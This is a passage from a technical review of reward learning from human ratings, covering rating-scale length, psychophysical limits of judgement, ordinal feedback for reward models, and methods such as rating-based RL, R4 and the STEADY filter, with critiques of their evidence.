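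The same principle applies to comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information about a reward difference is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of preferring the first option. A pair whose rewards differ by 3 carries 18% as much information about that difference as an evenly matched pair does about its own.

Fisher information applies near the true goal, which is unknown at the start. Li and colleagues use a rule that also works early on. For each gait, their algorithm computes the uncertainty in its prediction of the user's next answer and subtracts how uncertain the user would be. It then picks the gait with the largest difference. This favours questions whose answers are hard to predict but easy for the user to give. The algorithm plans only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. It is also designed to avoid gaits that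 the user is likely to put in the worst category, which gives up some information for the user's comfort.

### Why bisection fails with a human judge

With a perfect judge, a robot could find the goal quickly. If the goal lies somewhere in a 10-metre range, the robot first throws to the middle, and the judge's call rules out half the range. The robot then throws to the middle of what is left, and repeats. After ten calls, the remaining range is 1/1,024 of the original, or just under a centimetre wide.

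However, one wrong call discards the half that contains the goal. If each call has a 16% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 17% of the time. At that error rate, a robot that instead calculated a likelihood for every position could in principle find the goal in about 27 calls.

But a real judge makes more errors as the throws get closer to the goal, where the calls approach coin flips. With a judging error of 0.5 metres and every throw landing at the goal, the robot needs about 39 calls to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 10 centimetres, and about 3,900 to reduce it to 1 centimetre. Each further digit of precision takes a hundred times as many calls, whereas bisection with an error-free judge needs only three or four more.

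### How finely people can judge

Psychologists have measured in bits how much people can report about simple stimuli. In a typical experiment, a person hears one tone at a time from a known set and identifies it. People make no mistakes with two or three tones, but often confuse them when there are five or more. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected such results for pitch, loudness, taste, size and other attributes. The limit on what people could report averaged 2.6 bits, equivalent to using about six labels without error.

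Judging a position between two markers is the task most like calling throws. It had one of the highest limits, at 3.2 to 3.9 bits, or roughly 9 to 15 positions. In one of these experiments, observers who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 reached about the same limit as those who could name only the positions the experimenter used, so offering more numbers did not yield more information.

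When tones varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each attribute separately, their answers carried 7.2 bits in total. This was less than the sum of the limits for each attribute alone, but far more than any single scale has produced. A designer who wants more information per attempt may therefore do better to add a second question, such as whether the throw went left or right, than to add labels to the first.

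Miller listed the seven-point rating scale alongside the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was a coincidence.

The limit is puzzling because people can easily tell the same tones apart in pairs. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which listeners distinguished two neighbouring tones almost perfectly when those were the only two, but often confused them within a larger set. Moving the tones further apart hardly helped. In one experiment, people performed almost equally well on the narrowest set, which ran from 420 to 563 hertz, and the widest, which ran from 363 to 652.

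The errors also depend on earlier items. People judge an item as closer to the previous item than it really is, and as slightly further from the items before that. Stewart and colleagues explain this with a model in which people have no lasting internal scale, so they judge the difference between the current item and the previous one and add it to what they were told about the previous one. If that is right, a rating is partly a comparison with the previous item. A fair throw that follows a dreadful one would get a worse label than it deserves, and the errors in successive ratings would not be independent.

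Other psychologists dispute the mechanism. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, found that people became more accurate after a large jump between items, and argued that the model could predict this only by getting other results wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that a better fit of the model predicts the effect but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two later experiments that count against relative judgement. The dispute is about the cause of the limit, which has turned up for many kinds of stimulus and usually improves only slightly with practice. Applying the result to robots takes some caution, because a clip of a walking robot varies in many ways at once, and people who rate robots don't normally learn the correct answer after each rating.

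### What survey experiments found

Survey researchers have studied the number of labels by giving people the same questions with different scales. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, mostly students, rated the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 options, and the other was a score from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of the people repeated the ratings. The table shows the correlation between the two occasions and people's opinions of some of the scales, scored from 0 to 100.

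| Options | Correlation on retest | "Quick to use" | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 82 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 71 | 79 |

Consistency was highest with 7 to 10 options. The 2-point scale did significantly worse than scales with 6 to 10 options, and the 101-point scale did significantly worse than those with 8 or 9. Even so, people felt that the 101-point scale expressed their views best. Scales with 5 or more options agreed slightly better with people's overall rating of the shop or restaurant, but those differences weren't significant. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 options in general, and 5 or even 3 when people are short of time.

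Everyone in that study used every scale, so answers on one may have influenced answers on another. Simms, Zelazny and colleagues avoided this in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) by randomly assigning 1,358 undergraduates to a single format of a personality questionnaire, with 2 to 11 options or a slider. Scales with 2 to 5 options measured less precisely than the 6-option scale, and neither more options nor the slider improved precision further. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms explains that a precise scale doesn't enable people to make precise estimates.

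In the 2019 experiment, short scales were less precise but showed no matching loss of criterion validity, which is how well scores relate to the outside measures they should relate to. This complicates the case for longer scales. Consistency is a flawed measure of a scale's quality because personal habits, such as always choosing extreme labels, are consistent too. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites evidence that such habits can account for up to 25% of the variation in scores and may inflate reliability. In one study it cites, they accounted for a larger share of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one.

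Reviews give similar but not identical advice on how many response options to offer. An older review by Cox, summarised in *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, concluded that two or three options are too few, that more than nine are not worth having, and that no single number suits all purposes. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of health questionnaires that favoured four to six options. When questions had more than six, analysts typically had to merge some options to make the statistical model fit. Abulela and Khalaf, in *Does the Number of Response Categories Impact Validity Evidence in Self-Report Measures?*, call the earlier results inconsistent and recommend interviewing potential respondents about how they understand the options.

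Five to seven labels is therefore a reasonable default for a single question. But surveys usually add up several answers from one person about one thing, whereas a reward model may get only one rating per attempt and has to average out errors across similar attempts. The number of rating classes also affects how well a simulated agent learns, which questionnaire studies can't measure.

### Finer comparisons for training language models

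Language-model developers face the same choice when they ask people to compare two responses. Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the comparisons in the other two. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) cite this example in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* and argue, with a proof and an experiment, that every grade can help.

They turn each label into a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer response A. "Better" becomes 1, "same" becomes 0.5 and "worse" becomes 0. On a five-level scale, "slightly better" might become 0.75. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, training minimises

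−z log L(d) − (1 − z) log L(−d)

where L is the logistic function. With z equal to 1 or 0, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry training. A tie pulls d towards 0, and a label of 0.75 pulls it towards 1.10, the difference at which the model predicts that 75% of people prefer A. Unlike the ordered logit, the method has no thresholds to learn, because the designer fixes the numbers in advance.

#### The assumption and the proof

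The argument rests on one assumption, that the labels are unbiased. For any pair of responses A and B, the average label over annotators must equal the share of the population that prefers A. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses could be far off, but they averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

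Suppose 80% of people prefer A. For each scale, the table shows one way annotators can satisfy the assumption using only the two labels on either side of 0.8.

| Scale | Labels the annotators give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 80% of cases, 0 in 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 in 60%, 0.5 in 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 in 20%, 0.75 in 80% | 0.8 | 0.01 |

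The average is the same on every scale, so with unlimited data the learner would learn the same reward model. The finer labels vary less around the average, which helps when data are limited.

The proof turns a fine label into a coarse one by tossing a biased coin. A label of 0.75, for example, becomes "A is better" with 75% probability. Doing this to every five-level label in the table gives "A is better" in 80% of cases, exactly as on the two-level scale. A two-level label is therefore statistically the same as a finer label plus a coin toss whose randomness has nothing to do with the responses. Conversely, the fine label is the conditional expectation of the coarse one, meaning the average result of the coin toss once the fine label is known.

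Liu and colleagues then show that removing the coin toss can't increase the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a family of models can fit pure noise. It is calculated by giving each training example a random plus or minus sign and measuring how closely the losses of the best model in the family can match those signs. If the match can be close, good performance on the training data is weak evidence of good performance on new data. The result holds because the training loss is a linear function of the label. Averaging the coin tosses therefore averages the loss, and a learner that sees only this average can't choose its model to exploit particular tosses.

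The theorem shows that any unbiased scale is at least as good as two levels, and that knowing the exact share is at least as good as any scale. It doesn't guarantee that five levels beat three, because that also depends on how annotators spread their answers. If they use only the two ends of a five-level scale, the middle levels don't help. The result also concerns an upper bound on the error for new data and doesn't specify how much the error falls.

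#### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used a public set of about 77,000 response pairs to measure the size of the effect. They scored both responses in each pair with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and converted the score difference into a probability that response A is better. They drew random labels with two, three or five levels from these probabilities. They trained two small language models, Llama with 1 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, as reward models, five times on each kind of label. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better response in RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs come from other sources.

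| Training labels | Llama | Gemma | Llama, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.767 | 0.824 | 0.758 |
| 3 levels | 0.802 | 0.858 | 0.762 |
| 5 levels | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.766 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.819 | 0.870 | 0.780 |

In the first two columns, adding a third level produces most of the gain. Two more levels add 0.8 percentage points for Llama and practically nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the original data set, all accuracies lie between 0.933 and 0.940, and the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

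The last column comes from a rerun with a *hinge loss*, which stops penalising a pair once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. The order is the same, but the third level adds 0.4 percentage points instead of 3.5. So the large benefit of a "same" label depends partly on the training loss, and the data don't show why.

A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share labelled as ties. With ties only, both models failed, because a reward model that gives every response the same score fits such data perfectly. Both models were more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source with 25%, 50% or 75% ties than with none. On RewardBench, Gemma's score rose from 0.832 with no ties to 0.849 with 25%, then fell to 0.824 with 75%, while Llama did best with 75%.

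Ties had a much clearer effect on how well the predicted probabilities matched the exact ones. The measure is a loss, so lower is better, and a model that always answers "50%" scores 0.69. Gemma scored 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties, so without ties it was confidently wrong about how strong the preferences were. The likely cause is that rewards grow without limit when the data contain no mistakes. The procedure for drawing three-level labels never gives "better" to the response with the lower score, so the untied pairs contained no contradictions to limit the rewards. A tie limits them directly, because its loss rises as the two rewards move apart.

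#### Would people's labels be unbiased?

In all these experiments, a reward model supplied the probabilities, and a random draw turned them into labels with the correct average. The central assumption, that labels are unbiased, therefore held by construction. The results show how much finer labels help when they are unbiased, but they provide no evidence that human labels are unbiased.

One reason for doubt is that "slightly better" describes the size of a difference, but the method treats it as the share of people who agree. Everyone watching might agree that a throw 10 centimetres from the goal is slightly better than one 30 centimetres away, if marks on the ground make the distances plain. The share would then be 100%, but the method would use 75%. The numbers for the grades are also a guess. Agresti's typewriter-ribbon data gave grades of very unequal width under one model and equal steps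 under another, so equal spacing between 0 and 1 may be wrong too.

Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions to say that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the first response. The label would then have the meaning the method needs, but annotators would have to estimate other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people can do this.

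## How do robots and simulated agents learn from ratings?

A learner needs a rule that turns ratings into a reward function, and then a policy that earns high reward. The best rule depends largely on how many ratings people can supply. Someone wearing a walking exoskeleton may rate a few dozen attempts, while someone watching video clips can rate several hundred in half an hour. Researchers train neural networks when they have many ratings. When they have few, they have mostly used *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that predict a value for every possible attempt and measure the uncertainty of each prediction.

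Many of the experiments involve no human rater. Researchers take a task whose reward they know, hide that reward from the learner, and convert it into ratings using fixed thresholds. They can then measure exactly how well the learner does. But these simulated ratings don't reflect the fatigue of human raters, or opinions that differ from the programmed reward.

### Asking only when a rating would help

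An early line of work, from 2014 onwards, let a robot choose which of its attempts a person should rate. In the method of Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, the policy sets the parameters of a movement, and learning runs in rounds:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts and reduces each one to a few features of its outcome.
2. The reward model predicts a rating for each outcome, and the robot shifts its policy towards movements with high predictions.
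3. A formula called an acquisition function picks the outcome that seems most worth rating. If nobody has rated it yet and the model is uncertain enough about it, the person watches that attempt and gives it a number. The robot refits the model and repeats this step until no outcome qualifies.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar outcomes get similar ratings. Suppose a person gives the throw at 4.6 metres a rating of 1, on a scale where 0 is average. Assume that true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, that the person's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that similarity fades over a distance of about 1 metre. The model then predicts a rating of 0.67 for a throw at 5.2 metres. For a throw at 7.0 metres it predicts 0.04, because the rated throw is too far away to affect the prediction much.

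To decide whether to ask for a rating, the robot divides the standard deviation of its prediction, including the person's error, by the standard deviation of that error alone. The result is 1.7 for the throw at 5.2 metres and 2.2 for the one at 7.0. If the designer sets the limit at 2, the robot will ask about the second throw but not the first. It chooses only among attempts it has already made, since it doesn't know how to produce an arbitrary outcome.

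Most acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few evaluations. They are designed to find outcomes that may have a high value. Daniel and colleagues argue that what matters is the robot's final policy, so they propose expected policy divergence, which scores a question by its effect on the policy. They tested their methods on simulated tasks and real robots, and found that a reward model learned for grasping a box also worked for grasping a pestle.

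The researchers asked for numbers because a number can express a strong preference. The model assumes that the scale has equal steps and that people's errors are equally large everywhere on it. If a person reserves the top of the scale for tiny improvements, the learned reward will overstate those improvements.

### Ordinal labels and gaits to avoid

The exoskeleton system of Li and colleagues also uses a Gaussian process, but treats the ratings as ordinal. It links comfort to labels through an ordered logit, with thresholds the researchers fix in advance. Four parameters describe each gait: step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Dividing each parameter into 5 to 10 values gives 1,750 possible gaits. To save computing time, the algorithm considers a random 500 of them in each round.

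Before choosing among these, the algorithm removes gaits that the user would probably call "very bad". It keeps a gait only if

predicted comfort + λ × uncertainty > the threshold between "very bad" and "bad"

Suppose a gait's predicted comfort is 0.3 below the threshold, with an uncertainty of 1. A λ of 0.45 keeps the gait in the search, because adding λ times the uncertainty to the prediction puts it above the threshold, while a λ of −0.45 excludes it. In simulations, the stricter setting led to fewer very bad gaits and predicted labels for the remaining gaits about as well as an unrestricted search. The trials with people used the more permissive 0.45.

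Li and colleagues had three people without disabilities each rate 40 gaits as "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant that the user never wanted to repeat the gait, and "good" meant that they would happily walk that way for a long time. The researchers chose four labels because more would have made rating harder and the labels less reliable. The algorithm learned from the first 30 gaits and predicted the labels for the last 10. Most predictions were within one label of the user's answer.

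This test is lenient because always guessing "neutral" would also be within one label of every answer except "very bad", and the researchers left out gaits that the algorithm predicted would be very bad. The 30 training gaits were also less than 2% of the total. The fitted models were still plausible descriptions of each user's taste. All three users strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration, so a model fitted to their pooled ratings would have suited none of them well.

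The true reward for comfort is unknown, so Li and colleagues could only check predictions against further ratings from the same person. They report that these ratings were very noisy, perhaps because of the order of the gaits or the users' experience. They did not test the system on people with paralysis, for whom the exoskeleton is designed.

In 2022, Colomé and Torras combined ordinal labels with Bayesian optimisation in a method called ordinal inverse reinforcement learning. A person sorts a robot's attempts into three quality levels.

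### Rating clips for a neural network

A neural network can score every step of a movement without hand-picked features, but it needs more ratings than a model that uses them. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2024, adapted the approach of Christiano and colleagues so that people rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. The method computes the probability of each rating in three stages.

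The network predicts a reward for each step of a clip. The method adds these rewards up, giving later steps slightly less weight, to get the clip's predicted return. It then rescales the predicted returns of all rated clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Next, it places the boundaries between labels so that each label covers as many clips as the person gave that label. Suppose a person rates two clips "bad", two "fair" and one "good", and the rescaled returns are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The lower boundary goes halfway between the second and third clips, at 0.35, and the upper one halfway between the fourth and fifth, at 0.85. This matches the number of clips per label, but the clip at 0 may still be the one the person called "good". Training is meant to correct such mismatches.

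Finally, the method turns each return R into probabilities. If label i lies between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, its probability is proportional to

e^(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

where a larger k means a more reliable rater. With k at 30, the clip at 0.5 is "fair" with probability 0.98 and "bad" with probability 0.02. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual labels more probable, as in the ordered logit.

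The formula looks unusual, but it is closely related to the adjacent-categories model that Agresti fitted to the typewriter ribbons. The term −kR² appears for every label and cancels out. What remains for two neighbouring labels is

log(probability of label i+1 / probability of label i) = k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)

Two neighbouring labels are therefore equally probable at the boundary between them. Each label is most probable only roughly at the midpoint of its interval, although *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* describes the peak as being at the midpoint. In the example, "fair" peaks at 0.57 instead of 0.60, and "bad" is most probable at a return of 0.

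#### The number of labels

With simulated ratings, the best number of labels depended on the task. In Walker, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, more labels gave better results, and scales with five or six labels beat comparisons. In Quadruped, which has a four-legged figure, scales with two or three labels beat comparisons, but more labels gave worse results. The researchers suspect the cause was their simulated rater, which divided the range of possible returns into equal intervals. If most clips fall into a few of these intervals, the extra labels add little information.

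One of the researchers also rated clips of a running figure called Cheetah, using scales with two to eight labels and three training runs for each scale. Scales with three to seven labels did better than those with two or eight. This fits the survey results on scale length, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one rater who knew the purpose of the study.

#### Ratings against comparisons

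The same researchers recruited 20 people to test ratings directly against comparisons. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a swimming figure, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings per minute and 8.7 comparisons per minute, and generally found ratings less demanding, but they were evenly split on which format they liked more.

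Ratings did about as well as comparisons in Cheetah and somewhat better in the swimming task. Their advantage was clearer when the researchers kept only the three best participants in each task, but selecting people by their results can create a difference by chance. The backflip had no programmed reward, so the researchers judged it from videos and found the one learned from ratings closer to what they had in mind.

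The ratings in this study had only two labels, "good" and "bad". A rating and a comparison could therefore each carry at most one bit, and part of the advantage may come from people answering more questions. The study didn't test whether people do better with a graded scale. Its result also differs from the cup-and-ball experiments in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, where robots learned faster from pairwise choices.

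### Training on the order alone

The boundaries and the constant k are assumptions about how people use a scale. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) remove both in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Their method, Ranked Return Regression (R4), takes one clip with each label, ranks these clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the labels.

With n labels numbered from 0 to n − 1, the loss is the average of (rank − label)² over the n clips. Suppose a person rates a throw at 7.0 metres "bad" (0), one at 6.0 metres "fair" (1) and one at 5.2 metres "good" (2). A reward model that gives longer throws higher returns ranks them 2, 1 and 0, so the loss is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. A model that swaps only the bad and the fair throw has a loss of 0.67, and the correct order has a loss of 0. The sizes of the returns don't matter as long as their order is right. Kharyal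 and colleagues repeat the draw 64 times for each update of the network.

Because every draw includes one clip with each label, rare labels get as much weight as common ones. This helps when most clips are bad and only a few are good. But if a person used a label just once, that clip appears in every draw, and a mistake in its rating affects all of them.

#### How to make a ranking differentiable

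To train a network, a computer calculates how the loss would change if it nudged each parameter slightly. Ordinary ranks give it nothing to work with, because the second-best clip usually remains second-best after a nudge. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. The technique comes from Mathieu Blondel and colleagues, who published it in 2020. For two clips with predicted returns a and b, the soft rank of the first is

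0.5 + (a − b)/(2s)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The smoothing strength s determines how close two returns must be before the ranks start to blend.

Suppose the strength s is 1, as in the R4 experiments, and the model gives a bad throw a return 0.3 higher than a good one. The bad throw then has a soft rank of 0.65 instead of the correct 0, and lowering its return reduces the loss. But if its return is 2 higher, the soft ranks are exactly 1 and 0. Small changes in the returns no longer affect them, so these two clips can't correct the error. R4 also penalizes large rewards during training, which probably helps by keeping returns close together. In a test on balancing a double pendulum, 83% of runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

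#### What "minimal and complete" means

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises their loss exactly when it gives every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated one. They describe the set of solutions as *complete*, meaning that training doesn't rule out any reward function that fits the ratings, and *minimal*, meaning that the set contains no other functions.

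The proof assumes that people never mislabel a clip, that the network can represent the person's true reward, and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. A second version allows small errors in the soft ranks, up to 0.45 with three labels and 0.31 with ten. Two clips with nearly equal returns break this condition, because both of their soft ranks are off by about 0.5. However, training relies on close returns to reverse a wrong order.

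The guarantee would also hold for a loss that only counted wrongly ordered pairs of clips with different labels, because that loss has the same set of solutions. This set is usually large, and the theorem doesn't show which solution training will find.

Kharyal and colleagues also prove that the loss in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* can exclude the person's true reward, because it pulls clips with the same label towards the same return. The ordered logit has the same pull, since a "fair" label is most probable when a clip's return is in the middle of the "fair" interval. But the proof assumes perfect labels, while *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* assumes that people sometimes make mistakes. When they do, similar clips near a boundary get a mixture of labels, which counteracts the pull.

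A separate analysis of noisy ratings shows that the R4 loss is smallest when a clip's rank equals its average rating. Random mistakes are therefore harmless in the long run, provided better clips still get higher ratings on average. But an average depends on the numbers assigned to the ordinal labels, so R4, which uses only the labels' order when they are clean, relies on its equally spaced codes when they are noisy.

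#### Results with fixed sets of ratings

Kharyal and colleagues first compared the two losses on fixed sets of clips. All scores in the table come from the task's programmed reward, and higher is better. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Learning speed is measured over the whole training run.

| Task | Source of ratings | R4 | *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* | p, final score | p, learning speed |
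|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm reaches for a target) | Known reward | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted double pendulum | Known reward | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | Known reward | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| Reacher | 7 people | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot hops forward) | 6 people | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

R4 had the higher average in every row. The experiments with simulated ratings had only five runs per method, and the evidence from them is weaker than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, every task had a p-value below 0.03 for either speed or final score, but neither p-value for Reacher is that low.

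The rows with human ratings come from eight participants, some of whom rated both tasks. Each chose how many labels to use, ending up with 4 to 12, and could skip a clip or add a lower label after seeing something worse. R4 did better with these irregular scales, which is probably its most useful result. Participants rated the workload about 2 on a 1-to-7 scale on average, though the first three weren't surveyed about it. Nobody in the study gave comparisons, so the results show which of two methods uses ratings better, but not whether ratings are a better format than comparisons.

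People often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this to mean that human feedback captures preferences the programmed reward misses. The differences could equally be rating errors, and scoring the result with the programmed reward can't distinguish the two. Participants had also read instructions about which behaviour was better, such as slow, controlled movements near the target in Reacher. The experiment therefore didn't test whether R4 can learn a goal that differs from the programmed one.

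#### Results with ratings during training

In a second set of experiments, the learner received simulated feedback while it practised. The table shows average final scores, out of a maximum of about 1,000. The last column gives the best score among three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA).

| Task | R4 | *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
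| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 (QPA) |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 (SURF) |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 (QPA) |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 (SURF) |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 (PEBBLE) |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 (PEBBLE) |

These differences are large, but Kharyal and colleagues again overstate their statistical significance. They say R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals in three tasks, but it met their own criterion, a p-value below 0.0125, against all four only in Humanoid. They also say R4's final scores were significantly higher than those of all rivals in four tasks. The p-values for this claim match a calculation with about 50 measurements per method, although each method had only five runs. Measurements from the same run are not independent, so these p-values are probably too small.

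Unlike a person, the simulated rater could also sort clips into many classes without mistakes, using as many as 17 for the first 40 clips and 10 or more for later ones. A label from 16 classes can carry up to 4 bits, well above the average limit that Miller found for people. On the other hand, a comparison used no more of the budget than a rating, even though a person has to watch two clips to compare them.

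In one test, the double pendulum with a fixed set of clips, Kharyal and colleagues added errors by moving a share of the ratings up or down by one label at random. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as the older method with 10% altered. The reason, according to their noise analysis, is that errors equally likely in both directions leave the average ratings in the right order, even when most individual labels are wrong. The test therefore shows resistance to the kind of error that R4 handles best, but gives little evidence of how R4 would perform with a rater who is consistently too harsh on one kind of movement.

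### Ratings among six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues placed ratings in a wider comparison in 2025. They simulated six kinds of feedback for ten tasks, including walking, swimming, driving and moving an object with a robot arm:

- ratings from 1 to 10 for single clips
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations by a well-trained agent
- corrections, in which that agent improves on a given clip
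- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such descriptions

With error-free feedback, several formats led to good policies, and in three tasks some of these policies matched the agent that supplied the demonstrations. Both kinds of description generally did best, except in the swimming task, where demonstrations did best. Ratings were competitive with comparisons but not consistently better. Descriptions had an advantage because each one gives the reward for a single step, whereas a rating covers up to 50 steps and the learner has to work out which of them were good. However, Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

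Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. The errors often harmed the policies less than the rewards, and moderate errors sometimes improved the policies, especially when the feedback was corrections. They suspect that the errors keep the network from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips.

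The way Metz and colleagues simulated errors affects this ranking. They shifted ratings by a random amount within the scale, but flipped a comparison only if adding noise to the two returns reversed their order, which happens mostly with pairs of similar quality. They had also removed the most similar pairs beforehand. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious, and Metz and colleagues note that their method may understate such mistakes.

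When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, ratings and descriptions became noticeably less useful, while comparisons still worked relatively well. The full data sets had 10,000 clips, which would take a person about 12 hours to rate at the pace recorded in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, so the results with less feedback matter most in practice. This evidence against ratings is tentative, though, because Metz and colleagues calculated the rating thresholds from the full data and kept them for the smaller samples.

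A learned reward that correlated well with the true one didn't always produce a good policy. In Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, the correlation was high but the agents remained well below expert level. In Humanoid, the correlation was lower but the agents came close to expert level. R4 had a similar mismatch in the running task for Cheetah. Its learned reward ranked trajectories less like the true reward than PEBBLE's did (0.60 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its agents ended with a higher average score (748 against 464).

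## Do people use scales consistently, and do ratings agree with comparisons?

A simulated rater gives the same clip the same label every time, and its ratings never contradict its comparisons, because both come from one programmed reward. People are less consistent in both ways, and several studies have measured how much less by showing them the same material twice or in two formats.

### The same clips, judged twice

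Yu and colleagues asked 90 crowdworkers to watch a robot arm trying to press a button. Half called each three-second clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, everyone saw the same 100 again without being told. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not realise that the clips repeated.

The table shows how often a person's two judgements of a clip matched. The last column gives the match rate for someone who picks labels at random, each with equal probability.

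| What counts as a match | Observed | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, "good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| Same number from 0 to 10 | 25.2% | 9% |
| Numbers at most 1 apart | 58.2% | 26% |
| Numbers at most 2 apart | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference between the formats disappears when small mismatches are allowed. But a tolerance of 2 points counts up to five of the eleven possible scores as a match. At that tolerance, the scores are about as repeatable as ratings of "good" or "bad", and they distinguish only two or three levels of quality. Both groups took a little over 29 minutes, so scoring did not take more effort.

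Many people also shifted their standards between the two halves. For 74 of the 90, either the average score moved by more than half a point or the share of clips called "good" moved by more than 5 percentage points. Most of these people became more generous. Random slips don't explain this, because if people had changed their minds on a quarter of the clips at random, the share of "good" would have moved that far for about three in ten of them, but it did so for 33 of the 45 who used the two words. Shifts were more common among people who gave scores, with significant changes for 27 of them against 15 of those who used the two words.

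### Lenient and strict judges

People's ratings differ even more from other people's than from their own earlier ratings. In the same study, the typical scorer's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers. When the only options were "good" and "bad", the figure was 58%. Part of the gap between these figures is statistical, because a test on eleven levels can detect smaller differences than a test on two. The test also compares only how often people use each score, not which clips they give it to, so two people who rank all the clips identically count as different if one is stricter.

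Experts also differ in how they use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert annotators judged aesthetic quality both by scoring items from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The strictest annotator gave an average score of 2.30, and the most lenient gave 3.65. One annotator used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, for 10% of items, and another used them for 81%. If two such experts rate different items and a learner pools their scores, an item's apparent quality will depend heavily on who rated it.

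Comparisons remove this problem, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which item is better. Rankings built from each expert's comparisons correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings built from scores. Some of this modest advantage may come from having more data, since a ranking built from pairs usually draws on several judgements of each item. Personal habits still affect comparisons. Some experts never declared a tie, while others did so for up to a quarter of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

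### Correcting the scores before learning

If each score is labelled with the person who gave it, a learner can adjust for that person's habits. Yu and colleagues built a filter, STEADY, that does this by estimating where each person draws the line between good and bad. It splits a person's first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group. It then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two further apart, and moves outlying scores to the other group when the two overlap.

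In a simplified example with few scores, suppose a generous person's scores so far are 8, 9, 9 and 10 in the positive group and 5, 6 and 6 in the negative group. The group averages are 3.3 points apart. A new score of 7 would leave them 2.9 apart if it joined the positive group and 3.0 apart if it joined the negative one, so STEADY treats it as negative. A fixed cut at 5 would have counted it as positive.

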